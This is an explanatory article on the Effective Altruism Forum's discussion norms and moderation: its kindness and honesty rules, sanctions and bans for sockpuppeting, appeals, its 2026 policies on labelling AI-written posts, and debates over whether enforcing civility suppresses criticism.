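# The EA Forum's discussion norms and how they are moderated

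## What is the EA Forum, and what do its norms ask of people who write there?

Effective altruism is a movement and a field of research whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Its main causes are global health, the treatment of farmed animals, and the prevention of catastrophes, including any that advanced AI might cause. The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, is the movement's public discussion site. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, runs the Forum and employs some of its moderators.

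Anyone can read the Forum or open an account and write on it. Most writing appears as posts with comments beneath them. A quick take (formerly a "shortform") is a brief, informal post. Readers vote on all of it, and the votes add up to a score called karma, which both the text and its writer have. Votes from users with more karma count for more. New posts with high karma rise to the top of the Frontpage, the list that visitors see first. Moderators can categorize a post as Personal Blog, which keeps it public but hides it from the Frontpage by default.

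### How the rules grew

The Forum opened in September 2014 with Ryan Carey, a doctor then studying bioinformatics, as its administrator. Carey wrote in *10 reasons to explore the new effective altruism forum* that discussion among effective altruists had until then been scattered, and that it was hard to catch up on an issue or write a comment that lasted. The launch notice, *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum* (2014), appeared on LessWrong, an older site devoted to rationality and AI. Developers built the Forum from LessWrong's code, and at first it had no institutional affiliation.

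Carey planned to intervene only against spam, abuse, guilt-trips and socially or ecologically destructive advocacy. Carey recalled these criteria in 2021, in *Has anyone else noticed that the EA Forum moderation is quite intense*, while objecting to how far the moderators had moved from them. Readers of the launch notice already disagreed about moderation. One hoped the moderators would take seriously an essay called "Well-kept gardens die by pacifism", which argues that online communities decay when they won't turn bad contributors away. Another replied that the essay's advice came from a time when moderators could only censor or not censor, and that voting now lets readers find the good material themselves. Someone also suggested switching off the downvote button for the first few months.

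CEA became involved gradually. Before the 2018 relaunch, CEA's *Setting Community Norms and Values* described the Forum as one "which we help to run". The relaunch brought new code and a dedicated team, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry. It also brought a page of rules by Julia Wise and Aaron Gertler of CEA, the EA Forum's *How to use the Forum*. By early 2022, the page called for writing that was "accurate, kind, and relevant", and its list of things moderators might delete included "unnecessary rudeness or offensiveness" and any other behaviour that interferes with good discourse. Those two items go well beyond Carey's list, because rudeness covers much more than abuse and the second item has no obvious limit.

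According to the EA Forum's *Discussion norms* page, Lizka Vaintrob, who worked on the Forum at CEA, published the current guide on 28 April 2022. The team has revised it several times since. Vaintrob has left, and the byline now reads "EA Forum Team".

### Kind, on topic, honest

The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* opens with three essentials.

The kindness norm requires at least civility. Writers should avoid sneering and snark and generally assume good faith, and moderators may delete needless rudeness or issue warnings and bans for it. Substantive disagreement is "fine and expected", so the norm restricts only how people express themselves. Much of the later argument about the Forum is about whether anyone can police that without also restricting what people say.

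The norm of staying on topic rules out spam, promoting services, and changing the subject to something irrelevant. The topic is very broad, since the Forum is for discussions about improving the world.

The honesty norm rules out misleading or manipulating people. Writers should also convey how uncertain they are, give the true reasons for their beliefs, and be willing to change their minds. Someone who chose a charity because a friend works there, but argues for it on grounds of cost-effectiveness, hasn't given their true reasons, even if every sentence in the post is true.

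The guide uses "honest" where the older page used "accurate". This makes the standard fairer to apply, because an honest writer can still be wrong, and elsewhere in the guide the team advises everyone to assume that they are wrong about something.

### What moderators enforce, and what they only recommend

After the essentials comes a part headed "Strong discussion norms", with the note "We enforce these." It holds two lists of very different kinds.

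The first is a list of things to encourage. It includes a generous and collaborative approach, clarity about what would change one's mind, and "scout mindset", the writer Julia Galef's name for wanting to see what is there more than wanting one's side to win. It is hard to imagine a moderator enforcing a mindset. The second list is the one with force behind it, because it names what moderators may delete or edit out:

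- needless rudeness, deliberate trolling, hate speech, harassment and threats
- advocacy of major harm or of illegal acts
- information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do damage
- deliberate misinformation, spam, and advertising unrelated to effective altruism
- revealing the real name of someone who writes anonymously
- deliberate misgendering (honest mistakes are fine)
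- clickbait titles, so that "10 Ways To Do X" should become "How To Do X"

The current page keeps the older page's catch-all rule against interfering with good discourse, now with mass-downvoting as its example. A footnote narrows the definition of harassment, which includes menacing people or following them around the site but not criticising, downvoting or merely annoying them.

Under a separate heading, the team gives softer advice that it describes as useful but less crucial. It suggests that writers put a summary at the top of a long post, explain jargon, use headings, make concrete predictions, and avoid controversial examples that aren't central to the point. The team also says it does not worry about polish or the author's credentials.

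The strictness of the enforced norms varies with the subject. The more sensitive the topic, the more they matter and the more readily moderators will apply them, and once an argument heats up, new comments should become more thoughtful and substantive. A sarcastic aside that passes unnoticed beneath a post about spreadsheets could therefore earn a warning beneath one about sexual misconduct. Moderators sometimes give notice of this. One entry in the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* has Toby Tremlett, a moderator, restating "Be kind" at the head of a thread because the topic was heated and might have drawn new users. Without such a notice a writer has to guess, as the guide contains no list of sensitive topics. (It does have a separate rule about party politics, which mostly sends posts about candidates to Personal Blog.)

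### Disagreement, charity and steelmanning

The advice on how to disagree is further down the page, under "Special situations and topics", outside the part marked as enforced. Writers should approach a disagreement with curiosity, try to understand why the other person thinks as they do, and consider criticising in a supportive way. They may leave a discussion whenever they like. They should assume good faith and respond to "the strongest plausible interpretation" of what someone wrote, rather than a weaker one that is easier to attack. The last piece of advice matches a sentence in the guidelines of Hacker News, a technology discussion site from which the team acknowledges borrowing a few rules.

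The lines about curiosity and supportive criticism are older than the guide and were already on the 2018 page. Charity came up there only in a sample reason for a downvote: "I don't think you're being very charitable."

The line between advice and rules is less clear here than the headings suggest. Good faith appears both in this advice and under "Be kind", next to the warning about bans. The EA Forum moderators' handbook, *Some moderation team principles*, also lists "civility and charitable discussion" among the team's aims, so that people who join a discussion can expect others not to twist their words. A moderator who wanted to act on a hostile misreading could treat it as rudeness or as interference with good discourse. But a polite reply that is merely uncharitable doesn't break any of the enforced rules.

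The team recommends charitable reading, which is different from "steelmanning". Steelmanning means constructing the best available version of an opposing argument, whether or not the opponent made it. People often use the word to describe the Forum's culture, but it does not appear in the guide.

Suppose a user writes: "Bed nets are a waste of money. People just fish with them." (The comment is invented, and so are the answers.)

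A hostile reply might be: "So children should die of malaria because you once read something about fishing? Do some research before you post."

A charitable commenter might reply, "I take you to mean that enough nets end up as fishing gear to make the usual estimates of cost per life saved too optimistic. That would matter. Surveys of how many households still sleep under their nets a year later ought to settle it. Do you have one in mind?"

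A steelman of the case against bed net charities might read, "Mosquitoes in many places have become resistant to the insecticide, so even a properly hung net may protect people less than nets did in the original trials. I think this is a better objection than that people use the nets for fishing, and I'd want net charities to answer it."

The charitable reply drops the exaggeration and responds to the most sensible thing the commenter's words could mean. That reading has to be "plausible", so one that the commenter would not recognise goes too far. The steelman, which the Forum's advice does not require, may do more to get at the truth about bed nets, but it answers a point that nobody in the conversation has raised, and the person who was worried about fishing still has no reply.

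### Votes, pseudonyms and personal information

The strictest voting rules are against cheating. Users who upvote or downvote a series of someone's posts because of who wrote them, or who vote on the same item from two accounts, will "almost certainly" be banned. The norms also discourage asking friends or colleagues for votes, and especially asking them to downvote criticism of one's own work. The team suggests giving a strong upvote to something that will help readers do good or that taught the voter something important, but not merely because the voter agrees with it.

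Users may write under a pseudonym and hold more than one account, but they may not impersonate anyone or use several accounts to repeat the same opinion. Restrictions apply to the person, so someone banned under a pseudonym may not continue under their real name.

The EA Forum's *An update to our policies on revealing personal information on the Forum*, from February 2023, sets out three tests for personal information about other people: how sensitive it is, how relevant it is to a discussion that matters for effective altruism, and how public it already is. The moderators rarely remove such material unless someone asks, and they recommend checking damaging rumours before sharing them. As a middle course, writers can encode a passage in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that search engines miss it but readers can still decode it. One commenter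 on the post disliked the caution about rumours, arguing that many true stories are impossible to verify. The commenter also argued that more rumour would have helped in two cases, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to the movement, and recent complaints of sexual harassment. The moderators later added that they would start replying to anonymous accusations that came without evidence, to remind readers that anyone could have written them.

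### From norm to rule: AI-written text

The treatment of AI-written text shows how a loose expectation on the Forum can become a rule. In the mid-2023 version of the guide, the EA Forum team was strict only about bots, which had to have "(bot)" in their usernames. People who used an AI to help write a post and published it under their own name did not have to say so.

By early 2026 some users wanted more. Openness about one's reasoning has to include openness about AI, argued Fairless (2026), in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, and the Forum should adopt a norm to that effect. The contrary worry came from a pseudonymous user, midtermist12, in *midtermist12's quick takes*: scrutiny of AI-assisted prose would scare off non-native speakers, and experts with an hour to spare and no more. (The quick take ended by disclosing that an AI had helped to draft it.)

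*EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), introduced on 7 May 2026, required writers to place a note at the top of any post in which AI-generated text made up more than 10% of the final version. Tremlett and Francis chose this rule over banning AI-generated text or leaving the matter to karma. They thought a ban would hurt writers who find the tools helpful. They also thought karma alone would fail, because Tremlett had often seen posts that looked like good articles but contained perhaps two bullet points' worth of ideas, which readers discovered only after spending time on them. Writers could use an AI to find statistics if they then checked them, and could ask one for feedback on a draft. Having an AI write replies to build a reputation would count as spam and lead to a ban.

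This version lasted eight weeks. Some authors who had used AI only for research, or not at all, were adding disclosures they didn't need. Others published low-effort AI-generated posts with a note claiming they had edited the text substantially. Meanwhile, the moderators had been settling doubtful cases with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. They had found it "remarkably accurate" but published no error rate.

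On 3 July 2026 the moderators stopped requiring authors to disclose AI-written text and began using the detection software Pangram to label posts. Each new post now gets either no label or one of "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" and "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands over exact scores so that the labels wouldn't depend on Pangram being exactly right, and they set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the result in advance by saving a draft, and can dispute it with the moderators. Comments and quick takes aren't labelled, although the team would appreciate disclosure there.

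Some objections to the first version were about where the note had to go. A user called Austin wanted to keep an essay's opening line for the essay itself. Tremlett replied that disclosure is for readers, who shouldn't have to get halfway through before learning what they are reading. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher and long-standing member of the movement, pointed out that a notice at the top works as a warning, and that some people would choose a worse way of writing to avoid it. Tremlett agreed that part of the purpose had been to make AI drafting slightly less appealing. The automatic label resolves Austin's complaint about the opening line but not Cotton-Barratt's objection, which it may strengthen because authors can no longer word the notice themselves.

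A deeper objection is that the policy uses the wrong criterion. Brad West argued that an author can retell an AI's bad research in human prose and get no label, while someone who has checked every claim and reworked the wording with a chatbot ten times gets one. Vasco Grilo would have left the matter to karma. Nick Laing, who wanted a stricter policy, agreed that karma can sort good arguments from bad but replied that it can't show readers whose words they are reading, which Laing wanted to know. West's and Laing's views are largely compatible, since West cares about the quality of the ideas, for which authorship is a poor proxy, and Laing cares about who wrote the words. The label serves Laing's purpose fairly well. The moderators also use authorship as a rough guide to quality, since they expect fully AI-written posts to be weak or off-topic and have been moving more of them off the Frontpage.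 When a user on the EA Forum (2026) thread asked why anyone would assume that AI-written means low-quality, the reply was that this conclusion came from having read a great deal of AI writing so far.

LessWrong's policy, from March 2026, is stricter. Authors must put LLM output in visibly marked blocks, including human writing that a model has substantially revised. Software rejects posts if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector. LessWrong staff explained that they see prose as a kind of testimony. Readers want to know what the author believes, and an author who is asked "why are you so confident of this?" should not have to answer that a machine wrote the sentence. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who dictates drafts and has a model tidy them, proposed a milder rule, under which a tag on the whole post would show how much AI had gone into it. That is close to what the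 EA Forum adopted in July. A defender of LessWrong's policy replied that such a tag would achieve almost none of the policy's goals. If a post is half AI-written, a reader who sees "I was surprised by" cannot tell whether the author was surprised. The EA Forum's bands have the same limitation, because they help people decide whether to read a post but don't show which sentences AI wrote.

At the end of September 2026, nearly three months after the change, the EA Forum's copy of the guide still included the requirement to disclose AI text at the top of a post if it made up more than 10% of the post. The link beside the rule leads to the policy that replaced it, but a newcomer who doesn't follow the link may add a disclosure that is no longer required.

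## How do moderators decide, and what can they do?

Any user can start a case by choosing "Report" in the menu beside a post or comment, which sends a note to the moderators. In her guide, Lizka Vaintrob invites people to do this even if they aren't sure anyone broke a rule.

Automatic alerts can also lead to moderator action. One user commented on the guide that the team had privately warned them after an alert about how often they voted on another person's comments. The user suspected a false alarm, saying they had been reading the comments to understand the other person's thinking and had judged each one separately.

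Staff also check each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes up. Sarah Cheng, who ran the Forum until 2026, wrote that this should ideally take no more than a day (*All of Sarah Cheng's Comments + Replies*). One newcomer submitted a comment with an abrasive metaphor on 17 December, heard from the team on 6 January, and waited about another week for approval. The delay was partly due to the holidays.

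A moderator's published timeline from April 2023 shows what can happen after a report. At 10:49 on a Sunday morning, a new anonymous user published a post that was apparently a satire about sexual assault in the movement. The moderator saw the first report at 13:03 and opened a discussion in the team's private chat. A second report followed within the hour. Just before 17:00, another moderator, JP Addison, proposed a ban. At 21:47 the team noticed about six more reports and an unusual number of views. They banned the user at 22:06 and removed the post twelve minutes later.

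By then 55 downvotes had taken the post to −185 karma, low enough to hide it from anyone who wasn't looking for it. At least 84% of its views came from Twitter. The moderator thought the response time was acceptable for a Sunday, but said approving the post had been a mistake. They had read it as a tasteless complaint that the movement ignores reports of assault, and had worried about censoring criticism. They said they would ask a colleague in future before approving a doubtful first post.

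### The handbook's principles

That worry has a basis in the EA Forum moderators' internal handbook. Addison and Vaintrob published the handbook's principles section on 4 February 2025, and Addison described the principles as aspirational and mostly unchanged for two years.

The handbook's goal is a well-tended garden, but it warns that over-moderation also does harm. Users who fear a public scolding or a ban they can't understand will stop doing useful things, such as engaging critically with what they read. Moderators who step in selectively can also impose their own biases, so before sanctioning someone, they should ask themselves whether that person has criticised something they like.

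In unusual cases, moderators should apply the "could this be a policy" test, which means checking whether an action would generalise before they take it officially. For example, a moderator who wants to delete a crude joke about CEA should be prepared to delete an equally crude one about CEA's critics. Moderators should also be able to explain their decisions, and a reasonable person who learned how the team reached a decision shouldn't be surprised or upset.

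A moderator acting alone may make suggestions and issue warnings, but must consult the rest of the team before imposing a ban or other restriction. If the moderators can't agree, they may vote and accept the result. They try to appear mostly unified in public. They may reveal that someone disagreed, but not who.

The authors also want speed, because quick action shows other users that the norms are enforced and can stop a thread from getting worse. It is hard to have both. In the April case, five hours passed between Addison's proposal and the ban.

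### From a private message to a permanent ban

The measures, from mildest to harshest, are roughly these:

- A private message. Moderators have usually sent at least this to people who use the "Made me laugh" reaction to mock someone.
- A public reminder. On the EA Forum's list of moderator comments, Addison asks people who had begun questioning each other's motives to return to the arguments, and says that this isn't a warning.
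- A warning, which may be public. Addison gave one to a newcomer for a comment that would not by itself have justified a public warning, because the team has less tolerance for people who haven't yet shown that they can engage productively.
- A locked thread. Will Aldred, another moderator, closed one that had become a personal dispute and said that restarting it elsewhere might lead to bans.
- A move to Personal Blog.
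- A rate limit, which caps how often someone may post or comment.
- A temporary ban, typically of one to six months.
- A ban of many years, or one with no end date.

Moderators can also delete a post without taking further action, as they did when someone published an estimate of their chances of finding a suitable partner, with a link to a dating profile. They don't have to apply the listed measures in order. They indefinitely banned a newcomer who emailed the team to call them "dipshits" after waiting over a weekend for approval of a first post.

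### Making a post harder to find

A post in Personal Blog is off the default Frontpage but still appears in the list of all posts, on its author's profile and on the relevant topic pages. In mid-2025 Cheng announced that moderators could begin moving weak posts by new users to Personal Blog. As a rule of thumb, moderators could move such a post if they would otherwise have downvoted it, which Cheng thought might be less discouraging.

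Some users worried that it would put newcomers off. Jason, a frequent commenter, pointed out that people often open new accounts to criticise, so a rule about "new users" could bury criticism. Jason wanted someone independent of CEA to confirm decisions to demote certain critical posts. Cheng replied that anyone can look up which posts are in Personal Blog, and that the moderators had moved very few. One moderator who had moved a post there later said that the team probably shouldn't have, and called the distinction between the two categories "so messy".

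Posts about the movement itself go into a Community section, separate from the main list. The author or a member of staff applies the Community label, and only staff can change it afterwards, because other users might add or remove it to make a post less or more visible. One critic complained that the label "effectively suppressed" some posts while similar ones stayed in the main list, and that nobody outside the team knew why. A member of the Forum team replied that the criteria are on the Community topic page. Applying those criteria still requires judgement, and the staff who do so work for CEA, which many Community posts are about.

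Rate limits can be automatic. Also in mid-2025, the moderators adopted LessWrong's system, which slows down users who have low karma or whose recent writing many people have downvoted. Cheng said they hoped to hold back a growing volume of poor AI-generated text from new users. Jason objected that a committed group could silence an opponent with strong downvotes, and that one or two bad comments out of twenty might be enough to trigger a limit. Jason proposed that about two thirds of the votes should have to be negative, and that low-karma users should get a prompt review by a moderator who didn't presume the software was right. Cheng promised to consider this once the team had more data.

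Moderators also set limits by hand, sometimes strict ones. The user Yarrow Bouchard has been held to two comments a week since January 2026.

### Looking into votes

Moderators can see information that other users can't, namely the IP address (which identifies an internet connection) behind a post or comment, how a user has voted, and who voted on a particular item. According to the guide, they use this information only to detect things like mass downvoting and sockpuppets, which are second accounts used to vote or to pose as another person. To obtain it, they need strong reason to suspect that someone is getting around a ban or other restriction, or a severe safety concern. They promise never to share IP addresses, but they may explain a ban publicly even if doing so makes an anonymous user easier to identify.

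To see how someone has voted, moderators need a developer to query the database. The developer usually gives them anonymised results, and they decide whether to investigate further. If they do, a few of them learn who the user is and decide what to do. One moderator estimated that the team looks into a user's votes no more than once or twice a month on average. The team is deliberately vague about what prompts a search, since a full description of the checks would help people evade them.

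In two cases, some moderators had conflicts of interest with the user under investigation. The team revealed the user's name to only some of its members, and those who chose the penalty saw anonymised information. A commenter praised this and recommended doing it even when no moderator has a conflict, but thought the moderators should learn the name after finding a violation and before choosing the penalty.

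(Moderators can't read private messages. The messages aren't end-to-end encrypted, however, and the site also sends them by email, so developers could read them.)

The penalties for voting with more than one account have varied a good deal:

| What the moderators found | Ban |
|---|---|
| 12 double votes in one day, some of them for the user's own comments | 1 month |
| 13 double votes, most of them probably accidental, and a thread in which the user posed as two people | 2 months |
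| More than 200 double votes, some of them for the user's own comments | 6 months |
| Four extra accounts voting on and reacting to their owner's post | 6 months |
| Eight accounts downvoting an organisation's posts and upvoting criticism of it | Indefinite |

The number of votes explains only part of the difference in ban lengths. The ban for 13 mostly accidental votes was twice as long as the one for 12 votes in a single day, perhaps because the first user had also posed as two people. The indefinite ban was for a campaign against one organisation. The moderators haven't published a scale of penalties. One user, who had thought bans normally started at six months, asked why one was only a month and suggested stating the usual penalty so that newcomers would know how serious the offence is.

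Some users questioned whether self-voting deserves such attention. One argued that downvoting comments merely out of disagreement does more damage to discussion, and that moderators punish self-voting because it is easy to catch. Someone replied that people who upvote themselves from a second account knowingly deceive everyone else for their own benefit, whereas downvoting out of disagreement is a natural bias. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't settle what the penalty should be. The same person suggested permanently removing offenders' right to vote or to hold a second account, because they had misused those rights.

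### Ten years, twenty years

Bans apply to the person, so opening another account during a ban is a further offence. By default, the moderators don't check whether a banned user has other accounts, but they do if something gives them reason to.

In October 2022 the moderators concluded that a well-known critic of effective altruism had used a second account during a ban, and they banned the critic until October 2042. That December they gave a ten-year ban to someone who had opened a series of accounts during a six-month ban. They were less than 99% sure that any single account belonged to the banned user, but around 99% sure that at least one did. In both cases, they explained that they could no longer trust the person to follow the norms.

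The user confirmed it in a public reply. They had opened each account after losing the one before, regarded this as a protest, and said they had never used the accounts to promote themselves. The moderators later found what they believed was another account and made the ban indefinite.

One commenter called ban evasion a "relatively small crime" and thought the moderators valued civility above important discussion. The commenter said that the banned user's behaviour had been improving, and that an employee of a prominent effective altruist organisation would have been punished less severely. Another commenter replied that moderation means nothing if people can ignore it, and that the six-month ban had followed a series of shorter ones. This second commenter knew of no one who had done worse and escaped punishment.

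Moderators have good reason to act firmly against ban evasion, because a ban has no effect if someone can escape it by registering again. That justifies keeping a person out for as long as they keep evading, but it doesn't explain why the ban should last ten years. Even the user who defended the decision thought ten years "kind of silly" and would have preferred an indefinite ban with a later review. A third commenter proposed much the same, with a stated period after which the person could ask to return. This seems better than a fixed term, since it gives a banned user some reason to stop opening accounts.

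### Appeals

Anyone can appeal through an online form, either for themselves or for someone else, and may do so anonymously. The moderators, the Forum team and some other CEA staff can read the submissions. The guide says that the team is "working on a formal process" for someone outside the moderation team to review every submission.

At the end of September 2026, the guide still described the appeals process as unfinished. A commenter had already quoted the guide's promise of a process beneath an old ban notice, and asked who decides appeals, how far those people defer to the original decision, and whether the moderators may talk to them without the appellant present. The team has edited the guide since then, for instance to add the AI rule in May 2026, but has not changed the promise.

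For now, the moderators review their own decisions. When users appealed against a ban over a hypothetical question about killing, two moderators and an adviser to the team, none of whom had taken part in the first decision, replaced the ban with a warning and a rate limit. They explained that they had put so much work into the review because established users had raised serious points, and that they couldn't do the same for most cases involving newcomers or people in poor standing. An unknown user without such supporters may therefore get a much less thorough review, even though an outside reviewer would matter most for that user.

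### Public notices and private ones

The moderators used to post bans in a running thread of updates, usually with the account's name and the reason. Users argued about naming the accounts. In one vote-manipulation case the moderators published the name and then removed it, while in others they left it up, and several people asked for a consistent rule.

One user thought that being named publicly could hurt more than the ban, and that most people who upvote their own comments would stop if someone told them to. Another answered that the notices exist mainly to let everyone see whether moderators are acting on good evidence and treating people alike. A third worried that if the first offence brought only a private warning, more people would try it. Moderators could publish the offence, the evidence and the penalty without the name. This would serve most of the purpose of openness, but readers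 could no longer check whether well-connected people get lighter treatment.

More recently, the team has done more of its work in private. During a 2026 argument about the limit on Bouchard, a user asked the moderators to consider explaining their bans and rate limits publicly, since openness keeps them accountable. The person who received the private warning about voting also preferred public warnings. They wrote that public warnings encourage good voting, because everyone learns who broke the rules, and let others discuss whether a warning was fair. Later in the argument about Bouchard, Toby Tremlett, who now leads moderation, said that much of the work concerns civility. Tremlett likes being able to send someone a casual private message, because the infraction may be minor and a public warning is far more embarrassing.

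Tremlett's reason is good for small matters but much weaker for serious restrictions. In reply to the request for openness, Tremlett had already conceded that the team should probably put effort into public comments again and that it was unfair to leave Bouchard to explain the limit to other users.

The moderation team was still announcing some bans publicly in 2026. On 10 October 2026 the EA Forum's public list included a six-month ban for sockpuppeting, another for trolling and deliberately provocative posts, and a three-month ban for repeated rudeness after a warning. Cheng announced the three-month ban after the AI-text policy took effect in May 2026. People outside the team can't tell how many bans went unannounced.

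### Fewer people to do the work

More explanation takes more staff time, and the Forum has been losing staff. The team working on it fell from the equivalent of about five full-time staff to about two in 2025. In a 2026 post about leaving CEA, Sarah Cheng estimated that the figure was a little over 1.5. These numbers include engineering and events as well as moderation, but not volunteers' time.

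Cheng argued for more active moderation when handing the Forum and the moderation team to Tremlett, although the handover left fewer people to do it. Having stopped trusting the community to correct itself, Cheng said that the "laissez-faire community management of 2021" no longer seemed right. Drama attracted the most engagement and produced the worst comment sections. Cheng would have preferred a smaller, healthier Forum to a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet, and wanted to copy LessWrong's feature for displaying rejected posts, even though fewer people would post at first.

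During the argument about Bouchard, Tremlett had to leave for a family emergency, and a colleague told the thread that the other moderators didn't have the capacity to take over the discussion. After two months away, Tremlett described the team as "one dev, and one me". Tremlett agreed with critics that the Forum had been slightly too focused on growth, and proposed judging it instead by how useful it was to people already engaged in effective altruism. As of 9 November 2026, Tremlett had promised updates on the Forum's direction after the end-of-year fundraising season, but had not said whether public notices would return.

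## Does enforcing civility suppress honest criticism?

In the 2021 post *Has anyone else noticed that the EA Forum moderation is quite intense*, Ryan Carey objected to how far moderation had spread, mainly because moderators now advised and sanctioned people for their tone. Carey wrote that the movement needed more people "directly speaking harsh truths" and that a moderator who steps into such a conversation rarely helps. Other users can already vote a rude comment down, argue with it, or think less of whoever wrote it. Carey guessed that the Forum would improve if moderators did half as much, still deleting spam but staying out of the less clear-cut cases.

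Aaron Gertler, then the lead moderator, replied with figures. Since the relaunch at the end of 2018, the team had imposed two temporary bans, not counting spammers, and had sent 26 private messages to people who were breaking the rules or coming close. Thirteen of the messages were about writing that was unintelligible, not in English, or unrelated to effective altruism. Seven were about rude or insulting language, four about information hazards or personal information, and two about suspected mass downvoting. Gertler estimated that the team issued about one warning a month, roughly half of them for rudeness or insults. Users were posting about 40 comments a day.

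One user, who generally wanted more moderation, suggested doing more about people who consistently post poor material and less about rude comments with good content. Carey seems to have agreed, since the reply narrowed the original complaint to politeness.

Even that narrower complaint combines three questions: whether a rude comment contains any useful information that a civil one wouldn't, whom the rudeness harms, and whether moderators treat everyone alike.

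### One warning in 1,200 comments

At forty comments a day, or about 1,200 a month, moderators were issuing one warning for every 1,200 comments, and one for rudeness for every 2,400. Adding the previous year's eight private messages to the nine public interventions that Gertler listed gives a slightly higher rate, about one intervention per 900 comments. Rates this low should end any worry that moderators were constantly interrupting people.

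The warning rate can't show whether people were keeping quiet, because it covers only posted comments. It leaves out users who draft a harsh comment but don't post it because they saw what happened to someone else. Few warnings could mean that moderation deters people very effectively or that users are naturally courteous. Gertler also said that the team had begun to comment publicly more often, partly to draw attention to particular norms, and one public warning can influence many people who never receive one.

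Most of those 1,200 comments were probably never at risk of a warning. Suppose that one in a hundred harshly criticises a named person, and that all the warnings for rudeness go to such comments. (Both assumptions are invented.) There would be twelve of these harsh comments a month and one warning every two months, or one warning for every 24 harsh comments. That risk might well make a would-be critic hesitate.

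### The warning to John Halstead

Carey's example of excessive moderation came from an argument about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a major moral priority. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Belfield (2021) answered a short book by Phil (now Émile) Torres, a prominent critic of the movement who had linked longtermism to white supremacy. Belfield rejected most of the argument but called the book insightful and thought-provoking.

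Half an hour later John Halstead, who had won two Forum prizes, commented that this was very generous. He wrote that Torres accused people of white supremacy on the flimsiest grounds, out of personal vendettas, and had been accusing him of it for two years. Torres denied ever calling Halstead a white supremacist, and told him to produce evidence or take it back. Torres also repeatedly accused a co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge of lying, and called them a jerk.

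On 12 May 2021, two months after the thread began, the moderators banned Torres for a year, citing the swearing, name-calling, accusations of lying and a pattern of antagonism. They had examined material from both sides and thought the disputed statements were open to interpretation but clearly not deliberate lies. For example, the co-director had said that Torres, perhaps by accident, misrepresented themselves as working at CSER. Torres's Facebook and LinkedIn profiles had still listed CSER after Torres left, which Torres attributed to forgetfulness. The moderators said the ban had nothing to do with Torres's academic work, and that other people could still post, quote and argue for it.

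Alongside the ban, Gertler publicly warned Halstead for making strong negative claims about Torres without evidence. Halstead had since supplied the evidence privately, and Gertler told readers that the claims were broadly correct. The warning concerned only how Halstead had presented them.

This is an odd example of tone policing because Gertler was asking for proof, not politeness, and only proof helps readers decide what to believe. But it does fit the broader complaint that moderators were penalising sound criticism for its form.

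The warning surprised and disappointed Halstead, who felt he was being punished for having the courage to speak up. He said he couldn't publish private messages without Torres's permission, and that one screenshot would have been unfair to other people. The co-director, who had backed Halstead's claims without giving evidence either, thought the two of them should get the same warning for consistency.

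Gertler apologised at length beneath *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, saying that "warning" had been the wrong word and that a general reminder with examples from several users would have been fairer. Gertler also preferred Halstead's comment as written to no comment at all, but still upheld the norm. Halstead could have linked to the widely shared article in which Torres had attacked him, and Gertler thought this would have shown that Torres's denial was wrong. Without the link, outsiders couldn't follow the dispute, and a fairly new user had written to Gertler, unable to see why people were attacking Torres for language much like their own, or why they had downvoted Torres's denial without disproving it.

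Another user thought that the demand for evidence could still do harm. People sometimes can't put into words what is wrong with someone's behaviour, can't reveal how they know, or don't have the energy to write it up. A warning discourages them from speaking at all, and this user thought that was especially bad when the person warned had turned out to be right.

That objection is strong when the evidence is private, but weak when it is a public article, which takes a minute to link. A moderator could have replied to Halstead in March and asked for a link to the article. That would probably have helped the confused newcomer more than a warning in May.

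### Should popular comments get more leeway?

At the time of the dispute, Halstead's comment had 143 karma from 56 votes and was the second most upvoted on the page. Several users thought this counted against the warning, because they doubted that a comment so many readers valued could have undermined public discussion. One of them suggested that moderators should take karma into account.

Gertler accepted that the score showed many people found the comment valuable, but objected to letting it affect moderation, associating extra leeway for "valued" users with bad results in many other settings. Karma also can't show outsiders that a claim is true. Some voters knew the history or trusted Halstead, but everyone else saw only an accusation. Gertler imagined a stranger comparing the scores and concluding that Halstead was a popular member of the in-group and that the Forum was cancelling Torres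 for holding the wrong views.

The way the score is calculated supports Gertler's case. The score averages about two and a half points per vote because votes from users with high karma count for more. Established members, who were the most likely to know Halstead and to have heard about Torres, therefore had the most influence over the result. If high karma gave people more leeway, a well-liked member attacking someone most voters already disliked would need the least evidence, even though that is when readers need it most.

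Votes are also a poor way to tell someone what they did wrong. When one of Torres's replies fell to −14, Torres asked whether people were downvoting scholarship. One user answered with specific objections, but the score alone couldn't show whether readers disliked the argument, the tone or Torres. Carey was right that most moderation on the Forum happens through voting (one moderator later guessed that users do 99% of it), but a moderator can name the rule that someone broke.

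### Does a rude comment tell readers anything extra?

In 2023 Nuño Sempere, a researcher who had written over 100,000 words on the Forum, published *Brief thoughts on CEA’s stewardship of the EA Forum*. The essay is mostly about the site's design and cost, but Sempere also complained that moderators had "acted against disagreeable people that I liked". But Sempere added that the log of moderator comments showed that sanctions were infrequent, and that perhaps the ones against people Sempere liked had just been memorable.

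It was fair of Sempere to check, but a log of sanctions, like Gertler's figures, doesn't record people who leave voluntarily. Sempere was one of them, and moved to a personal blog partly because of how the Forum treated disagreeable people and partly because of the Forum's design, speed and cost.

In *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, Sempere (2024) brought this and other critical essays back to the Forum. The user JWS thought Sempere's examples mostly showed people being incredibly rude without helping anyone get at the truth. Sempere replied that JWS had picked the weakest example, and offered others. One was Halstead, who, by Sempere's account, had a bad day (apparently in a later incident), received very little empathy despite years of contributions, and left the Forum.

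In the same thread, Sempere had originally written, "I disagree with the EA Forum's approach to life", which JWS took as an attack on the kind of people who run and use the site. Sempere meant a large number of disagreements about moderation, curation, aesthetics and cost-effectiveness, and changed the sentence to say so. The new version is duller than the blunt original but much more informative. JWS apologised for the misreading and rewrote their own comment. No moderator had to step in, which is how Carey thought such things should go.

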